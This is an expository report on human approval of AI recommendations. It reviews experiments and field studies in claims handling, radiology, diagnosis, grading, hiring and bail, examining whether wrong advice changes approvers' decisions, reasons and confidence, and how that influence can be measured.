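# Human approval of AI recommendations and whether a decision can be shown unaffected by faulty advice

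## What an approver does and what it means for a decision to be unaffected

In many organisations, an AI system recommends a decision and a person, the approver, accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The usual justification is that the approver will catch the system's errors. An office can check how often her decisions are right once the facts are known. It is harder to check whether a wrong recommendation influenced her, because that depends on whether she would have decided differently without it.

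In a claims office, for example, an AI system may assess a householder's claim for storm damage. It receives the claim form, the policy, the weather records and the claimant's history, and recommends paying or refusing, perhaps with an amount, a fraud score and a few lines of reasons. The approver sees the recommendation beside the file and decides. The office then has a record of what the system recommended, what the approver decided and when, but not of what she would have decided with the file alone, because she never made that decision.

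Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the insurer's own account, describes a system of this kind that it launched in Australia in July 2025 for spoiled-food claims under 500 Australian dollars. Seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one task) check the coverage, the weather and the signs of fraud, among other things, and calculate the amount. The last agent summarizes the others' decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. A claim reaches human review less than five minutes after it is filed. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, a trade profile, adds that the summary contains the agents' reasoning and also serves as the audit trail. So the approver decides from the same document that an auditor would later use to judge her decision, and Allianz mentions no step at which she records her own view beforehand.

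People review AI recommendations in other settings too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge may receive three risk scores and a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* opens with a radiologist reading a mammogram on which an AI system has flagged a region as possibly cancerous. An AI agent may draft a message or propose an action and wait for its user to approve it.

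In six American states, private companies use AI to review requests for certain procedures under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails the coverage criteria before the company refuses it. The rule does not specify whether the clinician must read the request or the AI's output first. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that, even with this rule in place, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

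The approver and the system rarely work from the same information. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI advice to judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate the recorded characteristics an algorithm uses, such as age and charges, from things only the judge can see, such as an expression of remorse. They add a third factor, noise, which includes the judge's fatigue. An approver may therefore depart from a recommendation because she has information the system lacks, or because she is tired.

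In this report, advice means the recommendation and any score, reasons or options shown with it. Advice is faulty if it is wrong for the case or rests on false facts or invented sources. The decision without advice is the one the same approver would have made on the same case if she had not seen the advice, and a decision is unaffected if it matches that one. Her first judgement is the answer she records before seeing the advice. Counterfactual harm is a worse decision with the advice than the same person would have made without it. An office can gather evidence on these points in two ways. It can use a planted error, which is a recommendation it knows to be wrong, to see whether the approver rejects it. It can also arrange a blind re-decision, in which someone who sees neither the advice nor the earlier decision decides the case again.

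Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is one possible cause of over-reliance, but an approver can also check carefully and still accept a wrong recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to judging people's reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. It instead counts reliance as appropriate when an approver defers to a system she can expect to outperform her, even if the system errs on that occasion. This is a fair test of her policy, but it doesn't show how the advice affected her decision in a particular case.

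### Outcome, reasons and timing

Suppose a refusal proves wrong and the approver says that the advice did not affect her. She may mean that she would still have refused with only the file to go on, that her reasons would have been the same, or that she had made up her mind before she looked at the recommendation.

These claims matter to different people. The claimant's money depends only on the outcome, whereas an appeal against the refusal depends on the reasons. The timing of the judgement matters little in itself, but it is the only thing here that an office can record directly. Timing doesn't show whether the recommendation changed the decision, because an approver who forms a view first can still abandon it when she sees the recommendation, and one who reads the recommendation first may reach the same decision she would have reached alone.

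Calling a decision "the same" also requires another decision to compare it with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a mathematical treatment of what observers can infer about an AI's beliefs, defines the harm of a decision only relative to a chosen default decision.

The choice of comparison matters for advice too. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) compares a person who uses a decision support system with the same person deciding alone. The other natural comparison is with the same person receiving a correct recommendation from the system.

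The two comparisons can give different answers. Say a policy covers burst pipes only through a clause on its last page. The approver, working alone, would have missed the clause and refused the claim. The AI system also misses it and recommends refusal, and she refuses. The faulty recommendation changed nothing compared with no advice, but it probably cost the claimant the payment compared with correct advice, since a recommendation to pay that pointed to the clause would very likely have persuaded her. An office needs the comparison with no advice to decide whether to keep the system, and the comparison with correct advice to find out what the system's errors cost.

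Many experiments sort their trials by whether the advice was right, which brings them closer to the comparison with correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and in 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Such figures measure how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often the same people would have erred on the same trials without advice.

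### Three test cases

An approver accepts a wrong refusal that she would have made anyway. Her decision is wrong and unaffected, and the counterfactual harm is zero, because she had no correct decision to lose. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, build their analysis of AI in radiology on this distinction. They count the AI as the cause of a decision only if the clinician would have decided otherwise without it. Their probabilities, which they invented for illustration, come to the following for 1,000 patients:

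| | Right either way | Right only with the AI | Wrong only with the AI | Wrong either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer (200 patients) | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| No cancer (800 patients) | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

The clinicians make 200 errors with the AI, and they would have made 120 of those without it. Counting the errors doesn't show which 120 those are. Asking the clinicians afterwards may not help much either. Lehner and Yeo expect hindsight to convince experts, sometimes wrongly, that they would never have made the mistake themselves.

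Researchers also disagree about what to call an approver's wrong refusal when the advice did not affect it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found competing schemes for labelling each combination of first judgement, advice and final decision. Ten studies follow what the review calls the traditional view, that anyone who gives a wrong final answer after wrong advice has over-relied. Another ten follow a newer scheme that gives no label to cases where the first judgement and the advice were both wrong. Over-reliance rates from the traditional studies can therefore include people whose decisions the advice did not affect.

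Now take a judge who is inclined to impose 18 months, sees a recommendation of 36 and gives 24. She has rejected the advice, and a log of acceptances and rejections would show exactly that. Yet the sentence is six months longer than the one she had in mind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that, among the common measures of reliance, only the weight of advice extends to numerical answers like this one. It is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance between her first judgement and the advice:

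(24 − 18) / (36 − 18) = 1/3

The judge moved a third of the way toward the recommendation. This calculation attributes the whole movement to the advice, although she might have added a month or two on a second reading of the file. The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. If a correct recommendation would have been 24 months, and she had again moved a third of the way, she would have given 20. The faulty advice then added six months compared with no advice and four compared with correct advice.

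In the last case, faulty advice changes the reason given for a decision but not the outcome. A policy lapsed two days before a storm, and without advice the approver would have refused the claim for that reason. The AI system recommends refusal because its summary wrongly states that no storm reached the address. The approver refuses and copies the summary's reason into her letter. The claimant loses nothing that she would otherwise have received, but she may now spend weeks collecting weather records, win the point, and receive a second refusal. The same thing could happen under the Medicare scheme, where CMS requires a refusal letter to explain the decision in detail and lets the doctor resubmit as often as she likes. A doctor given a false explanation will correct the wrong part of the request.

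Studies that score only the final decision miss this. Raees and Papangelis mention one extension that grades explanations separately, since a correct recommendation can come with an incorrect explanation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied recommendations and reasons separately. For each of 121 participants, they built three AI advisors from a questionnaire about the participant's values. One advisor recommended the decision those values favoured but gave other reasons, one argued from those values to the opposite decision, and one matched both the values and the decision. Over eight everyday dilemmas, participants most often wanted to consult the advisor that shared their values but reached the opposite decision, in 40 per cent of selections. The study measured which advisors people preferred, not whether they would adopt an advisor's reasons.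 It suggests that people attend to reasons separately from decisions, so a record of decisions alone leaves out part of what advice may influence.

### Agreement and reliance

An approver can agree with advice without being affected by it, just as a judge can reject advice and still be affected. The Dane County trial illustrates this with real decisions. In this randomised experiment, chance decided in which cases the judge saw the risk scores and the recommendation, so the two groups of cases otherwise differed only by luck. Ben-Michael and colleagues had the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had, a difference of about 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Because most of the agreement was present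 without the advice, the 75.5 per cent figure alone could mislead someone into concluding that the judge relied heavily on the algorithm.

The rise of 5.6 points is a net figure, so the recommendation may have moved the judge towards it in some cases and away from it in others. No hearing took place both with and without the recommendation, which limits what anyone can infer about a single decision.

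Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write the difference between agreement and reliance into their definition. Their reliance level is the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>]

Here a is the final decision, y<sup>AI</sup> is the AI's recommendation, and y<sup>H</sup> is the person's own answer before she saw the recommendation. Reliance is undefined when y<sup>AI</sup> and y<sup>H</sup> are the same.

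Two approvers in the claims office each handle 1,000 files and in the end agree with the AI on 950. The first approver's own judgement matched the recommendation on 940 files. She switched to the AI's answer on 10 of the remaining 60, so her reliance level is 10/60, or about 17 per cent. The second approver's own judgement matched on only 600 files, and she switched on 350 of the remaining 400, a reliance level of about 88 per cent. Because their agreement rates are identical, the office would need their first judgements to tell them apart. Its ordinary records hold only the recommendations and the final decisions.

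## How often approvers follow wrong recommendations

Ordinary records don't show whether an approver relied on a recommendation or independently agreed with it, so most of the evidence on wrong recommendations comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes the clearest estimate from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product some credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

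Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

The inexperienced readers would have misread some of those mammograms anyway, so the advice did not necessarily change 80 per cent of their decisions on them. Sánchez adds that there was no real AI system, that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. On this view, the experiment establishes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

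In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI product and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something that was not an aneurysm, such as a loop in a vessel. The radiologists looked at the marks before the plain images, and rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present).

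Without the marks, the three inexperienced readers gave the harmless spots 19 ratings of 1 out of 30 (63.3 per cent). With the marks, they gave 7 out of 30 (23.3 per cent). The moderately experienced readers' count fell from 18 to 14, a change that chance could easily produce. The very experienced readers' count was 19 out of 30 both times.

The fall from 19 to 7 overstates the number of outright errors, since a reader who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" was still right. But the added doubt led the inexperienced readers to recommend more follow-up MRI scans for these spots, 21 with the marks and 9 without. The software also helped the same readers find real aneurysms. They found 69 per cent unaided and all of them with its help, so neither result alone shows the software's overall effect on junior staff.

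Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. So some people may accept wrong advice because they fear liability, without being persuaded by it. An approver in a claims office who has to justify every departure from a recommendation is in a similar position.

An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI, so they missed cancers that they would probably have found alone. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately filled the test set with errors. *Cognitive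 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a larger simulation in which wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline.

Senior radiology residents in one study resisted wrong advice almost completely, but early-stage residents did not. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 invented breast cases as written reports without images. Each case had two versions, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the expert answer and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3 per cent of cases with a good estimate and 45.3 per cent with a bad one. On malignant cases, their score fell from 92 to 48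 per cent. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7 per cent with good estimates and 89.3 per cent with bad ones. Each group had only ten residents, but the difference between a fall of 32 points and one of 1.4 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Physicians advised by a language model

The AI systems in these radiology studies gave a category, a mark or a percentage. A language model can give a whole argument, which may be harder to dismiss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a randomised trial to find out what happens when the argument is wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations at will.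 The recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians, but for the other 22 the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent in the group given advice containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with erroneous advice, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment.

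These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Half the cases came with correct advice in both groups, so if the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, also reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the error group may never have seen an error.

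The trial included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show that the training was useless. Both groups could consult ChatGPT, so it also doesn't show how the physicians would have done without it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, has the same two limits. All of them received ChatGPT-5.1 advice that was wrong in three of six cases, and one group also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). At least some of the damage from wrong advice is therefore avoidable, although the trial doesn't show how large the damage was.

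Physicians can also err by not following correct recommendations. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases using ordinary reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. The median scores were 74 per cent without the model and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would have done much better if they had adopted its answers. The researchers suggest that some dismissed correct suggestions because these contradicted their first impression, although they did not test this. Poor prompting is another possible explanation.

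### Teachers, faces and job applicants

None of these trials can show whether people defer to wrong advice because a machine gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with over 1,300 teachers in Greece, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Each teacher saw a piece of student work in her own field, with a score of five out of ten and a checklist of which parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an eight and others saw work that deserved a two, so the score was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had, then measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

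When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave final grades that were, on average, 22 per cent further from the correct grade than those of teachers who thought it came from a colleague. For example, if the colleague group's grades were off by an average of 1 point, the AI group's would be off by 1.22 points. When the score was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference. Every teacher saw a wrong score, so the experiment measures the added effect of the AI label but not the effect of seeing a wrong score in the first place. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the university's own account of the study, adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

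Two other experiments did not find that people followed AI advice more than human advice. In one that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In the other, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people recruited online judged whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with guidance, attributed to an AI for some participants and to humans for the others, which was correct half of the time. Participants with AI guidance agreed with it, on average, on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong, compared with 30.2 and 16.7 for those with human guidance. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically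 significant.

Participants agreed with 17.9 of the 40 wrong suggestions, but the guidance accounts for perhaps five or six of those errors, and the other 12 or 13 would have happened without it. Pearson and colleagues use a baseline of 67 per cent accuracy from an earlier study in which people judged such faces unaided, which implies about 13 errors in 40. The faces they selected were a little easier, with an average accuracy of about 71 per cent in the earlier study, which implies about 12 errors. Participants who said they had ignored the guidance agreed with 14 of the 40 wrong suggestions, which is close to the unaided figure.

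Correct guidance raised accuracy by nearly as much as wrong guidance lowered it. Overall accuracy was 66 per cent, about the same as the 67 per cent baseline, so a manager who checked only the overall figure would have seen no influence.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) covers the decisions closest to those of a claims office. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, another third received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received recommendations from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate,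 but the professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

The discriminatory recommendations were unfair but not necessarily inaccurate. In the banking version, the discriminatory model classified 91.7 per cent of applicants correctly and the fair one 84.5 per cent. Participants were also paid according to how an applicant they had chosen performed, so they had a reason to follow the discriminatory model. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The result is therefore weak evidence that professionals fail to notice bad advice, but stronger evidence that human approval alone doesn't remove a bias that the approver has no incentive to correct.

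### Courts and clinics

Judges are the best-studied approvers outside the laboratory, and the evidence suggests that they defer much less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges over-rely on the scores. Several studies report that judges often override the recommendations. In one of them, by Stevenson and Doleac, the recommendations' influence declined over time. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's error rates were not detectably different with and without the scores. Even in a laboratory study of similar predictions, participants changed their answer after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7 per cent of cases.

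This is good evidence against the idea that judges simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends. It is weaker evidence of how they treat a wrong recommendation. In the experiments above, the researchers knew which advice was wrong because they had designed it to be wrong. Nobody knows this about an individual risk score, because a defendant given a 20 per cent chance of reoffending may reoffend even if the estimate was a good one. Studies of courts therefore average over good and bad advice, whereas the laboratory figures mostly describe bad advice alone. The average effect in court could be small even if the effect is larger in cases where the score was badly off.

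Judges who often override an algorithm don't necessarily reject its wrong recommendations. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Others did worse, partly because they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct on bail.

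The largest trials of AI assistance in medicine are reassuring about its overall effect. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported breast screening. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. An early analysis of about 80,000 of the women found a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent in both groups. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

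These systems must have made mistakes during the trials, and some doctors presumably followed them, but the help outweighed the harm on the outcomes the researchers counted. We can't tell from the results how often a doctor accepted a wrong mark or trusted a missing one. Sánchez also warns that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit, but seldom a harm. This is partly why strong evidence of harm is lacking.

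Routine use of AI may also make people worse at deciding without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as only an early signal, because the mix of patients or the season may have changed as well. But if the decline is real, decisions made without advice are not a fixed standard for measuring the effect of faulty advice. An approver who has worked with recommendations for a year may decide worse alone than she used to, which would make the system's errors seem less harmful than they would have at the start.

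### Why the results differ

Part of the spread comes from what each study compares wrong advice with, and from how often the advice was wrong:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 correct ones | Correct advice |
| Kim and colleagues | False marks on 10 of 20 scans | No advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half of 15 cases | Correct advice |
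| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | Correct advice |
| Pearson and colleagues | 40 of 80 faces | No advice, from an earlier study |
| Goulas and colleagues | The only score shown | The same score from a colleague |

In the face experiment, the measured effect of wrong guidance depends on the comparison. People with AI guidance were right on 76 per cent of the faces when the guidance was correct and on 55 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. Compared with the unaided baseline, wrong guidance lowered their accuracy by only 12 to 16 points, because part of the larger gap is the benefit of correct guidance. That benefit must also explain some of the fall that Dratsch and colleagues measured, although their study wasn't designed in a way that shows how much.

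Expertise explains some of the remaining variation, but not consistently. In each of the three experiments that compared radiologists by experience, wrong advice affected the least experienced most. Yet the very experienced readers of mammograms lost 37 points, while the very experienced readers of brain scans and the advanced residents lost almost nothing. The Greek teachers with a postgraduate degree deferred more to a harsh AI grade than those without one.

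Whether the approver can check the advice may matter more. A specialist who sees a mark on a brain scan can look at the vessel and recognise a harmless loop. The advanced residents had the findings in writing and needed only to know what followed from them. Choosing the exact BI-RADS category of a mammogram is more a matter of judgement, and a neighbouring category may look nearly as good. AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez proposes a similar explanation, that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This remains a hypothesis, and the Greek experiment counts somewhat against it, since the AI label made a difference even though the teachers had a checklist.

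In most of these experiments, participants saw the advice together with the case. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, instead had 94 radiographers and students give their own answer on an X-ray image before seeing the AI's. The AI was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy overall, but not where it was wrong, and not for students on images showing an injury or disease. So recording an answer first did not make the wrong advice harmless. We can't tell from this study whether it reduced the damage, because no participant saw the advice first.

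The error rate is the hardest difference to interpret. Frequent errors may teach people to be wary, in which case the laboratory figures are too low for a system that rarely fails. Rainey and colleagues did find that participants' trust fell during the study. Rare errors may also be easier to miss because people are not looking for them.

A low overall error rate also does not mean that errors are rare among the recommendations that matter most. Kim and colleagues make this point about aneurysms, which only about 2 per cent of people have, and it applies equally to fraud. Suppose 20 of 1,000 insurance claims are fraudulent, and an AI system flags 19 of them but also 49 of the 980 honest ones. The system classifies 950 of the 1,000 claims correctly, yet 49 of its 68 flags are wrong. An approver who handles only the flagged claims would see wrong advice more often than the participants in any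 of the experiments that mixed right and wrong advice. A colleague who handles the other 932 claims would see only one error, a fraudulent claim that the system did not flag.

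## How a wrong recommendation changes a judgement, and whether the approver notices

A wrong recommendation can change an approver's judgement in several ways. She may start from it and adjust too little, or stop looking for facts that contradict it. It may also direct her attention, make her more confident, or take more work to reject than to accept. Several of these probably happen at once, and most experiments measure only the combined effect. They are still worth separating because she could notice some more easily than others.

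### Anchoring

An anchor is a number or answer that a person considers before settling on her own. On one account, she adjusts from the anchor and stops too early, at the first answer that seems acceptable. Suppose an approver working alone would have valued a claim at 4,000 dollars, but the AI system recommends 2,500. She thinks this is too low and adjusts upwards. Anything from 3,300 to 4,700 would seem acceptable to her, so she stops at 3,300. She has overruled the system, but the claimant still gets 700 dollars less than the approver would have awarded alone.

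An anchor can change a judgement even when it contains no information. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals a written shoplifting case. In one experiment, each participant set the prosecutor's demand by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. The average sentence was about eight months' probation after a 9 and about five after a 3, and experience did not reduce the effect.

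The dice contained no information about the case, so any movement toward the number rolled was a mistake. Moving toward an AI recommendation is often sensible, because the recommendation usually does contain information. The dice experiment therefore shows that an anchor can influence experienced professionals, but not how much of their movement toward real advice is due to anchoring.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, varied whether people saw an AI summary of customer reviews before or after four actual reviews. The 278 participants rated four Amazon products after reading the product description, and again after seeing the summary and after seeing the reviews. The summary changed ratings more when it came first. The reviews changed them about equally in either position, so seeing the summary first did not stop people from changing their minds when they read the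 reviews. An approver who reads the recommendation first may similarly correct herself if she then reads the file.

### Search and attention

An approver may not read a case closely if the recommendation makes her feel that she already has the answer. The nearest evidence comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In its five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could say "I don't know". The researchers chose details on which their AI system was nearly always wrong.

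In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a recommendation does in a claims office, the rates were 35 per cent without the AI and 1 per cent with it. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, the rates were 39 per cent without the AI and 7 per cent with it. The small penalty for errors made people somewhat more cautious, but those with the AI still declined far less often than those without it.

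Marcoccia and colleagues measured willingness to leave a question open, not how much evidence people looked for. An approver usually can't answer "I don't know", but she can ask the claimant for more documents or refer the case to a colleague, and she has less reason to do either if she thinks the answer is already on her screen. Wang and colleagues cite a web search finding that is closer to looking for evidence, that people who see an AI summary above the results are more likely to click on none of them. They may not click because the summary was good enough, so this is evidence of harm only if the summary was wrong.

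A recommendation can also affect which facts an approver notices. Englich and colleagues found that participants who had thrown the high number thought of incriminating arguments more readily. This suggests a different account of anchoring, in which thinking about a nine-month sentence brings to mind facts that would justify one. On this account, a recommendation to refuse a claim would lead the approver to notice the late filing and the missing receipt and to think less about the weather report that supports the claimant, though every fact she cites may be true. When the screening readers in Sánchez's review worked with the AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers that it had missed. The prompts may have affected them in a similar way, since a prompt in one part of an image gives a reader less reason to study the rest.

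*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) varied the emphasis of AI advice while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. In the study, 240 American investors ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI adviser, and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, and assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance. In half of the conversations, the AI tied its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, such as their job, age or income. Participants in these conversations changed their ranking more often (59.2 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others) and moved further toward the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

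There was no correct ranking, so this is evidence that people were influenced, not that they made errors. It also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because a personal argument may work by seeming more relevant or more considerate. But it shows that an adviser can change decisions by presenting the same facts differently, which is one reason explanations can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

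### Confidence without a change of answer

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) recorded confidence separately from the decision. Ten radiology residents in Romania read 112 mammography examinations without AI, giving each breast a BI-RADS category and a confidence score from 1 to 5. At least four weeks later, they reviewed the same images while able to see an AI system's output and their own earlier answers. This produced 2,230 pairs of readings.

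The category changed in 216 readings (9.7 per cent). In another 325 (14.6 per cent), only the confidence score changed. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with a confidence score of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0 to 81.3 per cent, but exact agreement with two expert radiologists on the category rose only from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The residents did improve at recognising the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, matching the experts on 82.3 per cent of these, up from 72.0 per cent.

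The residents also gave a reason for every change. For 271 of the 325 changes in confidence alone, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment". That reason fits poorly when the initial judgement stayed the same, but the only other options were that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, or "other/unclear". Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that read the images a second time without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the images again.

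If a wrong recommendation changes only the approver's confidence, the decision is unaffected in the sense used here, but the change can still matter later. An approver who is unsure about a refusal may ask a colleague to review it, or be quick to reconsider if the claimant complains. If a wrong recommendation makes her sure, she may do neither, and the log would show the same refusal in both cases.

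### The effort of rejecting advice

An approver can doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway because rejecting it takes longer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions tables. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

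Having to type a correction made participants less likely to reject figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. In the 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues report 68 per cent accuracy with this requirement and 66 per cent without it, and their statistical models showed no difference.

Whether this reluctance does harm depends on how often the advice is wrong and which mistakes matter most. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The numbers below are invented:

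| | Rejecting takes one click | Rejecting requires a written reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 50) | 15 | 20 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 950) | 95 | 57 |
| Total errors | 110 | 77 |

The written reason reduces the total number of errors by 33, but the approver now accepts five more wrong recommendations. If the office introduced human approval mainly to catch the system's mistakes, it has made that harder. To avoid this, the office could require the same amount of writing whether the approver accepts or rejects a recommendation.

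Beck and colleagues also compared types of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of the figures with a typing mistake, such as two swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those with an error that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. This supports the idea that people resist wrong advice better when they can check it easily. Participants spent about as long on tables with a wrong figure (54 seconds) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds), so an office could not have identified the wrong recommendations from the time spent on them.

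Neither a bonus for accuracy nor showing people three wrong figures at the start made a meaningful difference. Participants' attitudes mattered more. Those who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures.

### Systems trained on human approval

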